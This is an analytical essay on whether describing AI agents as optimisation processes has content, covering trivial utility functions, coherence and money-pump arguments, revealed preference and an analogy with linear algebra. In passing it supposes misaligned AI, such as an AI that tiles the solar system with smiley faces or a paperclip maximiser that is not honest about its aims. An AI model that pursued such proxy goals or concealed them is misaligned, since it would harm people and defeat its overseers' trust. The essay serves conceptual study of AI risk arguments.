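# Is it an empty claim that an artificial agent is an optimisation process?

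## What does it mean to call an AI an optimisation process, and what would make that empty?

In the broadest sense, an optimisation process is one that brings about outcomes that rank high on some ordering. A chess program produces positions that rank high for one of the players, and a cattle breeder produces cows that rank high for milk. Mathematicians and engineers also use the word in a narrower, undisputed sense, in which optimising means finding the input that gives a function its largest or smallest value. Since the early 2000s, writers on the dangers of AI have applied the broad term to artificial agents, meaning programs that take in observations and choose actions, and have drawn conclusions from it about how a very capable agent would behave. Critics reply that the description fits anything, so calling an AI an optimisation process is about as informative as saying that linear algebra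 describes it.

### Why "optimisation" and not "intelligence"

The term "optimisation process", in this use, comes largely from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal for what a safe AI should aim at, Yudkowsky (2004) warned that "superintelligence" was a misleading name for what he had in mind, and that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate.

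In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a 2008 post, Yudkowsky traced the idea to an unfinished science-fiction story of his. He had treated human intelligence and natural selection as opposites, because evolution does not look ahead. The story needed a physical effect that forced a certain outcome and constrained earlier events to fit, without any thinking. He decided that all three were cases of a process that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He preferred this wording to "achieving goals", because people who hear the word "goal" picture an agent that wants something. They then ask whether the agent would have the wisdom to choose better goals, or would notice that its programmers had meant something else. People have little reason to ask this about a mechanism that simply forces an outcome.

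The best-known definition appeared in print in Yudkowsky (2008), *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*. In a draft of that chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) defined an optimisation process as one that "hits small targets in large search spaces" and so has coherent effects on the real world. His example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He can predict where the car will end up without being able to predict any of the turns. He introduced the term just after mocking the argument that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The obvious way to fix that argument is to consider motive as well as capability. Yudkowsky thought this distinction was useful but still borrowed from the way people think about people, and he spoke of a "target" instead. Natural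 selection counts as an optimisation process in his sense, although it has no mind. When a reader of his 2008 post *Optimization* pointed out that nobody builds a car without a society behind him, Yudkowsky gave this as a further reason for saying "process", since a nuclear power plant requires an economy and a history of science, and no single optimiser made it.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) replaced "machine superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer" because of the connotations of "intelligence". They cited psychological studies in which laypeople associate intelligence with being creative, careful and socially competent, and dissociate it from dishonesty. They suspected that people feel warmly about intelligence and so credit the intelligent with other virtues. Researchers can do this too. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall had suggested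 that machines may turn out more moral than humans, citing in part the negative correlation between criminality and IQ. A superoptimiser that maximises paperclips is very good at getting paperclips, but the name doesn't imply that it will be honest about doing so, modest enough to stop, open to moral argument, or conscious. Davis's wiki entry *Really Powerful Optimization Process* likewise recommends that phrase because it avoids suggesting that such a machine would be a successor species or a god.

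"Optimisation" has an unwanted association too, since "optimal" is praise in ordinary English. *Optimization* uses the example of a Toyota Corolla to show that something can be optimised without being optimal. Better cars are possible, but almost every other arrangement of the Corolla's atoms would not be a car.

The label appears early in arguments for AI risk. An undated guide to agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), also titled *Optimization*, says that a powerful optimisation process steers the future towards its target, so the value of the future depends on what the target is. Human values are hard to specify, and a powerful system whose target omits some of them may bring about a world that lacks those values. Yudkowsky held that such an argument requires only that the system has the power to steer. If a machine wipes out humanity, he argued, it makes no difference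 whether anyone thought it "really intelligent".

### Objective, utility function, policy, history

An objective is a rule for scoring outcomes as better or worse. For a car's route planner, an earlier arrival is better than a later one. A utility function is an objective that gives each outcome a number, and theorists use it to represent an agent's preferences.

When outcomes are uncertain, the size of the utilities matters as well as their order. Suppose the ring road always takes 30 minutes, while the road through the centre takes 20 minutes four times in five and 60 minutes when the bridge is up. A preference for arriving earlier does not settle which road to take. If utility is minus the number of minutes, the centre road has the higher average, at −28 against −30. If utility is minus the square of the minutes, the ring road does, at −900 against −1,040. Both functions rank 20, 30 and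 60 minutes in the same order, but the best road is different under each.

The planner's policy is its rule for what to do in each situation, such as turning left at a particular junction in particular traffic. A planner can implement a policy with a long table of junctions and turns or by searching the map each time, and a passenger may be unable to tell which.

A history is the full sequence of the planner's observations and actions, including every traffic report and every turn from the front door to the airport. Two histories can end at the same place at the same minute. An objective that scores only the place and time of arrival must rank them equally, but an objective over histories can favour the drive that went past the lake. The choice between these kinds of objective matters because, as one reader observed in the comments under *My Naturalistic Awakening*, every agent trivially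 maximises some utility function if utility functions may range over whole histories. Another replied that standard frameworks use histories with good reason, because pleasure takes time and someone who values it cannot score a frozen instant. So histories are hard to rule out altogether, even for someone who wants to block the trivial cases.

### Three claims that share a word

A person who calls an AI system an optimisation process may mean that its training optimises a score, that the trained system itself optimises something, or that the system steers the world towards some outcome.

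The claim about training is plainly true of most machine learning, because it describes what the training procedure does. Suppose a company wants a neural network to plan routes. Its programmers choose a training objective, which is the score the procedure should improve, such as how often the network picks the same turn as an experienced driver. The procedure then calculates how a small change to each of the network's internal numbers would affect the score, adjusts the numbers slightly to improve it, and repeats this many times.

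A network trained by an optimisation process need not optimise anything itself. A network trained to plan routes, for example, may have learned only a huge stock of habits, such as "second exit at this roundabout", and have no mechanism for comparing routes. In that case, only the training procedure did any comparing. A system can also optimise without being trained. In an older kind of route planner, programmers wrote the search for the shortest path by hand, and the planner compares routes when it runs that search. This report uses "learned optimiser" for a trained system that searches among options by some objective. The usual term in the literature is "mesa-optimiser".

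Even a learned optimiser need not pursue the training objective. In an early example from Yudkowsky, an AI trained to make humans smile might acquire a utility function that it could satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. It is easy to confuse the training objective with the goal an agent learns. Muehlhauser and Helm describe the reinforcement learning agents of their day, which learn from a numerical reward, as agents "whose only goal is to maximize expected reward". That is correct for the idealised agents of theory, which their inventors define as reward maximisers, but for a trained network it is a guess about what the training produced.

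The claim that a system steers the world is also separate from the claim that it represents an objective and chooses by it. A route planner may find excellent routes without changing where any car goes, if nobody looks at its screen. Natural selection has produced working eyes and wings without representing an objective or choosing by one.

The early texts already conflate the last two claims. *My Naturalistic Awakening* begins with a process that narrows the future by whatever means, and its fictional example has almost no inner workings. By the end, Yudkowsky is picturing one particular design, a mind with a model that links actions to outcomes and a utility function over those outcomes. A commenter objected at the time that any intelligent agent sometimes acts to bring about a certain kind of future, but that it does not follow that the agent has a utility function and maximises its expected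 value. Muehlhauser and Helm's "superoptimizer" also has a "goal system", so the switch from "intelligence" to "optimisation" did not remove talk of goals from everyone's account.

### Five things "empty" can mean

Critics who call the label empty may be making any of several complaints, and a reply that disposes of one can leave another untouched.

One complaint is that the label is true by definition. If a planner's objective is defined as whatever it ends up doing, no fact about the planner could show that it doesn't optimise. In the comments under *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a reader offered a three-line program that outputs A, then B, then A again for ever, as an example of something that maximises no utility. Another reader replied with a utility function for it, which assigns 1 to alternating between A and B and 0 to everything else. To answer the complaint, one has to fix the objective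 by something other than the behaviour it is supposed to explain, such as what the system computes or how it behaved on earlier occasions.

A different worry is that the label is true of everything. Under *Belief in Intelligence*, another of Yudkowsky's posts, one commenter called pinball machines optimisation processes for moving coins in through a slot and out through a locked door, and another suggested gravity. A claim can be true of everything without being true by definition. That all bodies attract one another, for example, had to be discovered. But a label that fits pinball machines cannot by itself show that AI is a special danger. One reply is to find something that doesn't qualify. *Optimization* gives a case from biology, in which gene variant A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A. Yudkowsky says a process that cycles like this is not optimising. This exclusion is open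 to doubt because, as a commenter noted, a prisoner whose jailer offers food, water or a book every few hours will also sensibly vary his choice. The other reply is to treat optimisation as a matter of degree, just as measuring temperature is useful even though everything has a temperature. Yudkowsky proposed a measure of this kind, in bits, for how small a target a process hits.

Another objection is that the label cannot be refuted. If the car misses the airport, one can always say that the planner must have been aiming for somewhere else. A commenter on *Optimization* remarked in 2008 that unless we restrict the preferences a system might have, we can explain any behaviour as the optimisation of some preferences. The reply in the thread was that a belief about preferences has to make some outcomes more surprising than others before they occur. *Belief in Intelligence* illustrates this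 with the chess champion Garry Kasparov. The prediction that he will win is compatible with a vast number of final positions, but a vast number of others would prove it false. The claim that he is trying to win could therefore turn out to be wrong, unlike the claim that he is optimising something or other. Anyone who uses the label can answer the objection only by naming the target in advance.

A claim can be broad without being vague. The class of positions in which Kasparov has won is very wide, but any given position is clearly inside or outside it. "The AI steers the future" is vague until someone specifies which region of the future, by what date, and compared with what would have happened otherwise. The guide to agent foundations, *Optimization*, reports that researchers in the field agree the concept is central but do not agree on what it is, "either formally or intuitively". A precise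 definition would answer the charge of vagueness if people could apply it to a real system. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can measure optimisation exactly outside small, formal domains, but he defended the concept as an ideal that cruder measures approximate.

Last, the label may be true and even testable, but useless for prediction. "This stone is optimising for the bottom of the hill" could turn out false, since the stone might lodge behind a root. But anyone who knows the slope already knows where the stone will probably go, and being told its aim adds nothing. To show that the label is useful, we need a case in which someone who knows the goal predicts better, or with less work, than someone who does not. *Optimization* states this test in terms of message length. Describing a system's goal and how powerful it is should shorten the total description of what happens next, and if it does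 not, there is "no predictive benefit" in using the label. Yudkowsky's example of a system that passes is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its human opponent can hardly guess its exact moves, but can predict quite safely that it will win.

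## Can any behaviour at all be described as maximising something?

Yes, if the person describing the behaviour can choose the objective after seeing it. A reader of *My Naturalistic Awakening* did this for a program that outputs A, B, A, B and so on forever, and the same method works for any policy. A history is faithful if every action in it is the one the policy picks in that situation. Let U(h) = 1 if the history h is faithful, and 0 otherwise. A system that follows the policy always produces a faithful history, so it always scores 1, the highest possible score, and therefore maximises U. A function built after the fact to give 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else is a trivial utility function.

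### A robot that twitches

Suppose a robot twitches three times, each time left (L) or right (R). There are eight possible histories, from LLL to RRR. If the robot twitches left, right and right again, its trivial utility function gives 1 to LRR and 0 to the other seven, so the robot has maximised its utility.

Suppose an onlooker hears, before the robot's first twitch, that it maximises some function of this kind. There are eight candidate functions, one for each possible history, and she can rule some out as she watches.

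| Twitches seen so far | Candidates that still fit | Candidates with L next | Candidates with R next |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| L | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| LR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| LRR | 1 | – | – |

The remaining candidate functions always split evenly over the next twitch, so she can never do better than guess. She knows which function is right only when there is nothing left to predict. The function doesn't give her a shorter description of the robot either, since she needs the same three letters to specify it as to write down what the robot did.

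The same thing happens on a larger scale with a robot that responds to its surroundings. If a lamp shows red or green before each of three twitches, the robot has seen one of two colour sequences by the first twitch, one of four by the second and one of eight by the third. A policy must therefore specify 14 responses, which gives 2¹⁴, or 16,384, deterministic policies, each with its own trivial utility function. After a complete run, the onlooker has seen 3 of the 14 responses, and 2,048 policies still fit what she saw. If the lamp starts with the other colour on the next run, these policies are again evenly split on what the robot will do.

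The recipe scores the history as a whole because scoring each twitch separately could make a different policy the best one. Suppose it gave one point for each twitch that matched the robot's policy, and the policy began with a left twitch that knocked the robot's own off switch and ended the run. Following the policy would earn 1 point. A robot that started with a right twitch would get no point for that step but could earn 2 by following the policy afterwards. With the all-or-nothing score, the short history gets 1 and every other history gets 0.

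Describing a robot that twitches at random as a maximiser requires a different function, because a maximiser can choose at random only between equally good options. A constant function makes all options equally good by giving every history the same number. Every other policy also maximises this function, so it can rationalise all behaviour.

Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, argue that maximising a single number cannot make an algorithm fair to people. In a footnote they exclude objectives that can be defined only after the event. They grant that anything maximises the function that is 1 for what actually happens and 0 for every other possibility, but say that this function is not "optimizable" in any useful sense. To optimise a function, a person or a machine has to be able to score options that nobody has tried yet. An engineer could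 not build a champion chess program from its trivial utility function, because the engineer would already need the program to find out which moves score 1. Kloumann and Tygert see a similar circularity in "survival of the fittest" when "fittest" means whatever survives.

Physics has a universal description without this defect. According to the same memo, the universe, as a closed system, always follows a path that makes a quantity called the action stationary, at least so far as its evolution is deterministic. This means that a slight change to the path would barely change the action. Physicists can write down the formula for the action beforehand and calculate the path from it, which they couldn't do with a function they had to read off the path.

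### Epicycles

A critic can accept the recipe and still think it a poor way to understand anything. Goertzel (2015) does so in *Superintelligence*, a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of that name. Goertzel, who develops AI in the open-source project OpenCog, thinks Bostrom exaggerates the danger from advanced AI. He allows that a utility function might be able to model what any finite system does, but says the exercise soon resembles "Ptolemaic epicycles". In the ancient astronomer Ptolemy's system, the planets moved on small circles, or epicycles, whose centres travelled round larger ones. The system has become a byword for a theory that its defenders can always save by adding another part.

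The trivial utility function is less useful than Ptolemy's circles. Once astronomers had fitted the circles to past observations, they could predict roughly where Mars would be next year, but the trivial utility function doesn't help the onlooker predict anything the twitching robot will do.

Goertzel argues mainly from the example of people, whose goals change constantly and have only a limited influence on what they do. Economists have struggled to fit utility functions to human behaviour even in economic life, where they should work best, and he thinks the prospects are worse for art, science and romance. OpenCog has formally stated goals and is far more goal-driven than any human, but he reports that its goals only guide the system, alongside other processes that can help to redefine those goals.

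He also predicts that once AI systems are vastly more intelligent than people, goals and utility functions will probably not characterise their intelligence well, and that the paradigm of "intelligence as optimization" may look as limited to them as a dog's idea of the good life looks to us. He prefers the idea of open-ended intelligence, from David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, in which an intelligent system drops old goals and forms new ones as it develops, much as a growing child does. He argues that a system that may design any successor it likes is more likely to outcompete one that must pass on its own utility function, because it has more options.

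The argument from competition is weaker than it looks, because a system with a fixed objective can also build successors very unlike itself, so long as they serve that objective. And if a utility function can model any finite system, it can model one that keeps changing its goals. So Goertzel's forecast has to mean that AI will outgrow the useful kind of description, in which a fairly stable objective helps someone predict its behaviour. On that reading, "this AI is an optimiser" could turn out to be false, as Goertzel expects, so his objection is not that the label is empty.

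### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Nobody in decision theory relies on the trivial function to justify talk of utility. The usual justification is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Going out without an umbrella, for instance, might give a 0.2 chance of staying dry and a 0.8 chance of getting wet. If an agent's preferences between prospects satisfy four axioms, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, states the axioms in roughly this way:

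- Completeness. For any two prospects, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity. If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
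- Independence. If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of A and otherwise C to the same gamble with B in place of A, whatever C is.

The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0. The utility of an outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with chance p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. If a woman would exchange a week by the sea for a 70 per cent chance of a world cruise and a 30 per cent chance of staying at home, but would not accept worse odds, the week by the sea has utility 0.7. Independence lets us replace every outcome in a complicated prospect with its equivalent gamble, so she can choose between prospects by comparing their overall chances of the cruise.

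The utility function therefore summarises preferences that the agent already has, and the agent need not contain or consult it. The summary can be very short, since ten numbers are enough to determine every choice among ten outcomes, including all 45 pairs and the infinitely many gambles over them. An agent that violates the axioms has no such summary, so it is informative to say that an agent satisfies them. But the axioms do not limit which outcomes an agent may like or what counts as an outcome. Without uncertainty, there would be no gambles for continuity and independence to apply to, and the axioms would require only that the agent rank outcomes without going in circles.

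### Money pumps and whole histories

A coherence argument, which Bales traces to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and to Yudkowsky, extends this theorem from rational choice to AI. The argument is that an agent that does not choose as if it were maximising expected utility will accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. A sophisticated AI is unlikely to let this happen, so it will probably behave as an expected utility maximiser.

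The standard example of such a series is a money pump. Suppose that an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, in each case strongly enough to pay 1 for the exchange. It starts with A, and a trader offers it C for A plus 1. The agent accepts because it prefers C to A. It then accepts B for C plus 1, and A for B plus 1. It now has A again and is 3 poorer, although it considered each trade an improvement, and it loses another 3 each time the cycle repeats. No utility function over A, B and C fits these preferences, since it would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

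Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered this argument in 2018, and Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, restates his answer. Any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility for some utility function. A creature that twitches on the ground, for example, may have a utility function that equals 1 if it does what it actually does. The victim of the money pump can likewise have a utility function that assigns 1 to any history in which it swaps A for C, C for B and B for A and pays 3 along the way, and 0 to every other history. Under that function, the agent gets the maximum utility by trading, and would have got 0 if it had refused.

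Preferences over histories need not be so contrived. AI Impacts published the example of a traveller who flies out and home again, ending up where she started with less money. The airline claims to have money-pumped her, but she is not worried, because she wanted the trip. Bales shows how to make sense of a similar pattern by attaching times to outcomes. An agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Perhaps it prefers a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3. These preferences are not circular, because an apple at time 1 and an apple at time 3 are different outcomes. If a theorist may always draw distinctions this fine, no series of choices can prove that an agent's preferences are circular, because each offer comes at a different time.

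So the trades in a money pump are a loss only if we assume something about what the agent cares about. An agent that cares only about A, B, C and money has good reason to avoid circular preferences among A, B and C. But the coherence argument gives no reason to think an AI's concerns will be like that, and the AI might be like the traveller or the twitching creature. AI Impacts presents this as more than a disagreement over the term "goal-directed", because Shah rejects the original argument's conclusion that coherence and a few further assumptions imply danger from AI.

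A defender of the coherence argument can reply that training will supply the missing reason. Companies score an AI in training on results, such as whether its program runs, and an AI that spent its budget going round in circles would score badly. Training would then remove a preference for going in circles, even though logic permits it. This may well be right where training scores results. But the reply is about how companies train AI and what training does to a system, so it needs evidence about those things, which the theorem doesn't provide.

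### Does avoiding exploitation require maximising expected utility?

Bales also doubts the coherence argument for reasons independent of the trivial utility function. One is that the known money pumps cover only three of the four axioms. Philosophers have offered pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, although Elliott Thornley disputes the one for completeness where AI is concerned. Nobody has found one for continuity. Suppose that an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B for certain than accept any risk of C, however small, for the sake of A. If A minus a penny is still better than B, this agent will pay a penny to escape a risk of C, whether the risk is 10 per cent, 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent or smaller still. That may be odd, but the agent gets something for its penny each time and never faces a certain loss. An AI that put infinite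 disvalue on the suffering of infinitely many people might behave like this. It could avoid every known money pump and still not satisfy the theorem's axioms.

A theorist could use a weaker formal model that doesn't assume continuity, but she could then predict less about what an agent will do. Or she could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, which Bales thinks is worth taking seriously as long as we remember that it is a simplification.

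Bales also doubts that advanced AI will avoid exploitation altogether. Consider a company board that decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board's preferences then run in a circle even if no member's do. Many boards vote this way despite fierce competition, so either exploitation is a minor risk for companies or the benefits of voting outweigh it. Bales admits that the example is only suggestive. A board has to settle disputes between people with different interests, which a single AI may not have to do.

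His more careful argument weighs the benefits of satisfying the axioms against the drawbacks. Circular preferences do an agent much harm only if somebody knows about them, wants to exploit them and is able to. Someone who owns none of a rare mineral, for example, cannot exploit an AI's odd preferences about it. Satisfying the axioms also does not protect an agent from the usual ways people exploit one another, such as lies, threats and superior knowledge of the stock market. The drawbacks include the effort, which developers could spend on making the AI better at something else. Exact maximisation over finely described possibilities also requires more computation than any real machine can carry out. And if an AI with circular preferences built a successor without them, the successor would disagree with it about at least one choice.

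Bales concludes that pressure to avoid exploitation will push AI towards approximating an expected utility maximiser, especially in situations that it meets often and that carry a real danger of exploitation. This is much weaker than the original conclusion, but it is still a prediction that could turn out false.

Even if the coherence argument worked, the trivial utility function would make its conclusion worthless as it stands. Bales points out that the utilities and the probabilities in an expected utility calculation are both unconstrained. Restricting the utilities is not enough if an agent may believe anything. If a man walks into a downpour without an umbrella, an observer can say that he wants to get wet, or that he wants to stay dry and is certain the rain is about to stop.

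These objections apply to different readings of the claim that an AI will maximise expected utility. If outcomes can be anything, no behaviour violates the axioms, and nobody needs a money pump to show that a system maximises something. If outcomes are limited enough for some behaviour to violate the axioms, the claim has content, but the lack of a money pump for continuity and the doubts about exploitation count against it. A defender who uses the first reading to make the claim certain and the second to make it interesting has not shown either.

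### How restrictions restore content

As a remedy, Bales proposes limiting the utility functions that can be attributed to an AI. The limit cannot be arbitrary, so there must be some reason to think it applies to AI. That reason might come from studying present training methods, or from general considerations such as a preference for simple functions. Arguments that AI will seek power also depend on a restriction of this kind. But adding the restriction means that the argument no longer yields predictions about AI from almost no assumptions, which was much of its appeal.

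An example from revealed preference, a method in economics, shows how much a restriction on utility can rule out. A buyer has 9 to spend on whole apples and pears, and she spends all of it each time she shops. When apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, she buys 4 apples and 1 pear. When apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, she buys 1 apple and 4 pears. Suppose that her utility depends only on the fruit she takes home, that it stays the same from day to day, and that she always prefers more fruit to less.

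No utility function of this kind fits both purchases. At the first prices, (1, 4) would have cost 6, leaving her 3, which was enough to buy one more of each fruit and get (2, 5). She chose (4, 1) instead, so she likes (4, 1) at least as much as (2, 5). She must also like (2, 5) more than (1, 4), so u(4, 1) is greater than u(1, 4). At the second prices, (4, 1) would have cost 6, and the remaining 3 would have brought her up to (5, 2). She chose (1, 4), so by the same reasoning u(1, 4) is greater than u(4, 1), which contradicts the first result.

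The restricted claim also yields a prediction about her second shopping trip before she makes it. At the new prices there are five ways to spend exactly 9 on whole fruit: (9, 0), (7, 1), (5, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 4). Her first purchase rules out the last two, because she could have afforded either on the first day but chose (4, 1), which she can buy on the second day with money to spare. By contrast, the onlooker who had seen the robot twitch once could not rule out either direction for its next twitch.

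If we drop any one of the three assumptions, we can easily find a function that fits. Perhaps her tastes changed overnight from apples to pears. Perhaps she doesn't care how much fruit she has, so a constant function fits. Or perhaps she enjoys serving her guests whichever fruit is expensive that week, so her utility depends on prices as well as on fruit. Any of these might be true of a real person, and an economist could look for further evidence of it. But an economist who adopted whichever explanation saved the claim each time a purchase contradicted it would end up with the trivial utility function again.

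The victim of the money pump is in a similar position. Suppose its objective depends only on what it holds at the end, it values money, and it knew which offers were coming. Then no utility function fits what it did, because it could have refused every trade and finished with both A and the 3 it spent.

For choices that involve chance, the best-known case is the Allais paradox, which Kloumann and Tygert cite as an example of how people actually behave. Many people would take £1 million for certain over a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million, a 10 per cent chance of £5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people would take a 10 per cent chance of £5 million over an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. Suppose that utility depends only on the money they end up with, and that getting nothing has a utility of 0. The first choice then implies that 0.11 × u(£1m)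 is greater than 0.10 × u(£5m), and the second implies the reverse, so the restricted claim is false for these people.

Describing the outcomes more finely makes it true again. Suppose £1 million is worth 10, £5 million 12, and nothing 0, but ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million is worth −20. The certain million then scores 10 against 9.9 for the gamble, and in the other choice the chance of £5 million scores 1.2 against 1.1 for the chance of £1 million. This is a reasonable account of someone who hates regret, and it can be tested as long as the −20 has to stay the same in her other decisions.

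It is harder to say where to draw the line for AI than for fruit. One proposal is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a single moment, but that excludes aims that take time, such as pleasure or running a whole marathon. A less drastic option is to group together histories that no customer or training process would distinguish. LRR and RLR would presumably fall into the same group, so a utility function over groups could not single out LRR, but it could still have "ran the whole distance" as an aim. People could disagree about which differences a training process detects, and they would have to settle that by examining the process.

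The trivial utility function shows that "this system maximises some function of its history" is true of every system, and so can't be used to predict anything. A more specific claim about what a system maximises can still have content. Any ten points on a graph lie on some curve, if the curve may bend often enough, but it takes a measurement to find out whether they lie on a straight line. Similarly, calling an AI an optimiser is not trivial if the speaker specifies what its objective may depend on, what form it may take and how long it stays the same. Neither the theorem nor the trivial function can settle whether the resulting claim is true of any actual AI.

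## Is "it is an optimiser" like "it can be described with linear algebra"?

Linear algebra is the mathematics of vectors, which are lists of numbers, and matrices, which are tables of numbers that turn one vector into another. Engineers use it to work out the forces in a bridge, physicists use it to describe atoms, and economists use it to trace how the price of steel affects the price of cars. Someone who hears that linear algebra can describe a machine therefore learns almost nothing about it, because the machine could be a lift, a camera or a missile.

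A critic can say the same of "optimisation process". If every possible behaviour fits some objective, then the label fits any AI, dangerous or not, so the fact that it fits this one is no evidence of danger.

The comparison works for the phrase "can be described with linear algebra". But mathematicians also call some systems linear, and the claim that a given system is linear is much stronger and often false.

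### Being linear and having a linear description

A rule f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all inputs x and y, and if multiplying an input by some number multiplies the output by the same number. If a bucket under a tap holds 2 litres after one minute and 4 litres after two, and the volume is a linear function of time, the bucket will hold 6 litres after three minutes. A third measurement can therefore show that a system isn't linear. A colony of bacteria that doubles every hour could also start with 2 million and 4 million, but it would then reach 8 million.

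It is much easier to find a linear description. Take a machine with three states, which moves from state 1 to state 2, moves from 2 to 3, and stays in 3 once it is there. As a rule on the numbers 1, 2 and 3, this is not linear, because a linear rule that sends 1 to 2 must send 2 to 4. But we can write the states as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) instead, with a 1 in the place of the current state. The following matrix then describes the machine exactly:

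```
0  0  0
1  0  0
0  1  1
```

Column n gives the state that follows state n. The first column is (0, 1, 0), or state 2, and the other two are (0, 0, 1), or state 3. To apply the matrix to a vector, we multiply each column by the matching number in the vector and add the results. Applied to (1, 0, 0), the matrix gives the first column, so state 1 leads to state 2. The matrix also works when the state is uncertain. If the machine is equally likely to be in state 1 or 2, the vector is (½, ½, 0), and the matrix turns this into (0, ½, ½).

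This works for any rule on a finite number of states. But we had to know where each state leads before we could fill in the columns, so the matrix only repeats the list of moves in another notation. The matrix also quickly becomes unmanageable. A machine with 300 on–off switches has 2³⁰⁰ states, so its matrix would need more columns than there are atoms in the observable universe.

For systems with infinitely many states, the mathematician Bernard Koopman introduced a linear description in 1931. It tracks measurable quantities of the system instead of the state itself. If the state moves from x to F(x) in one step, the Koopman operator K turns a measurement g into a new measurement Kg, whose value now is the value g will have one step later. In symbols, (Kg)(x) = g(F(x)). K is linear however complicated F is, because adding two measurements and then waiting a step gives the same result as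 waiting a step and then adding them.

Suppose a system starts with the number 3 and squares it at every step, giving 9, then 81, then 6,561. Squaring is not linear, but we can describe the system linearly if we track x, x², x⁴, x⁸ and so on, all at once. This list starts as (3, 9, 81, 6,561, …) and becomes (9, 81, 6,561, …) after one step. Each step just removes the first entry and moves the others up one place, which is a linear operation. The problem is that the list contains the system's whole future from the start.

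The trivial utility function makes any behaviour optimal by scoring whole histories, much as a mathematician can make any motion linear by including every possible measurement in the coordinates. Both methods enlarge the space of descriptions until one fits whatever happens. To make a claim that could be false, a theorist has to decide what the objective may depend on, and a mathematician has to fix the coordinates, before seeing the data.

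A new set of coordinates can still be a real discovery. If a number is squared at every step, its logarithm doubles at every step, so the number's whole future can be predicted from a single value of the logarithm and a single rule. Engineers who study turbulent flow use Koopman's operator to look for a small set of measurements that behaves this simply, though a chaotic system may have no such set that works exactly. An objective over histories can be informative in the same way if it is short and stays the same, like "run the whole marathon".

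The parallel is not exact. Once we have fixed the coordinates, a few measurements can refute linearity. But even after we have fixed what an objective may depend on, no behaviour can refute maximisation, because a constant objective makes every action optimal. The speaker also has to restrict the objective's form, as when we assumed that the fruit buyer always prefers more fruit to less.

### Made of matrix multiplications

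AI also has a more literal connection to linear algebra, because neural networks do most of their computing by multiplying matrices. Each layer of a simple network multiplies a vector by a matrix, adds another vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, such as one that replaces every negative number with 0. *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, a post whose title is a deliberately dry name for deep neural networks, describes them as a curve-fitting technique that can approximate any function, given the right numbers. So we can infer little about what a system might do from the fact that it is a neural network. The same arrangement of layers could sort X-rays or play draughts, depending on the numbers in its matrices.

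A network of this kind is not itself linear. If it consisted only of matrices, having many layers would be pointless, because a stack of matrices is equivalent to a single matrix, just as doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six. The nonlinear function prevents this. It leaves 1 unchanged but turns −1 into 0, whereas a linear function that leaves 1 unchanged must also leave −1 unchanged. Calling a neural network "just linear algebra" leaves out the step that lets it do more than one matrix could.

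*Anna Karenina, a Book Like Any Other* makes fun of people who belittle AI because "it multiplies matrices". Its narrator opens Tolstoy's novel, finds nothing but ink on paper, and posts a damning review. The novel is ink on paper, but that doesn't show that it is bad. The joke works equally well against people who fear AI, because a description that general can't show that a system is dangerous either.

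Like "can be described with linear algebra", "trained by optimisation" is true of nearly every neural network in use, so it doesn't help us tell one from another. It also gives us little information about what the training produced. Suppose a program fits a straight line through the origin to the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 7) by adjusting the slope to minimise the sum of the squared errors. The best slope is about 2.21. The program has optimised something, but the line it produced doesn't optimise anything. A large network may contain something far more complicated than a slope, perhaps including a search procedure, but we can't infer that from the training alone.

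People often make a related mistake about language models. Developers train these models to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and some people conclude that a model is fundamentally only a next-token predictor. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* calls this a confusion of levels. Evolution optimised the human genome for survival, sex and child-rearing, but nobody concludes that a woman doing a crossword is trying to have children. According to the essay, on the levels where an AI is a next-token predictor, a person is a predictor of the next piece of sense data.

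"Trained by optimisation" is more useful when the speaker also names the training objective. If a company trained a network to predict French text, we can expect the network to do better on French than on Basque. Even without knowing the objective, we can infer that no programmer wrote down the network's behaviour. An engineer can read the code of a hand-written route planner to find out what it will do at an unusual junction, but a trained network has no comparable text to read. That is a reason to be careful with trained systems, though it does not show that they have goals.

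### Theorems and purposes

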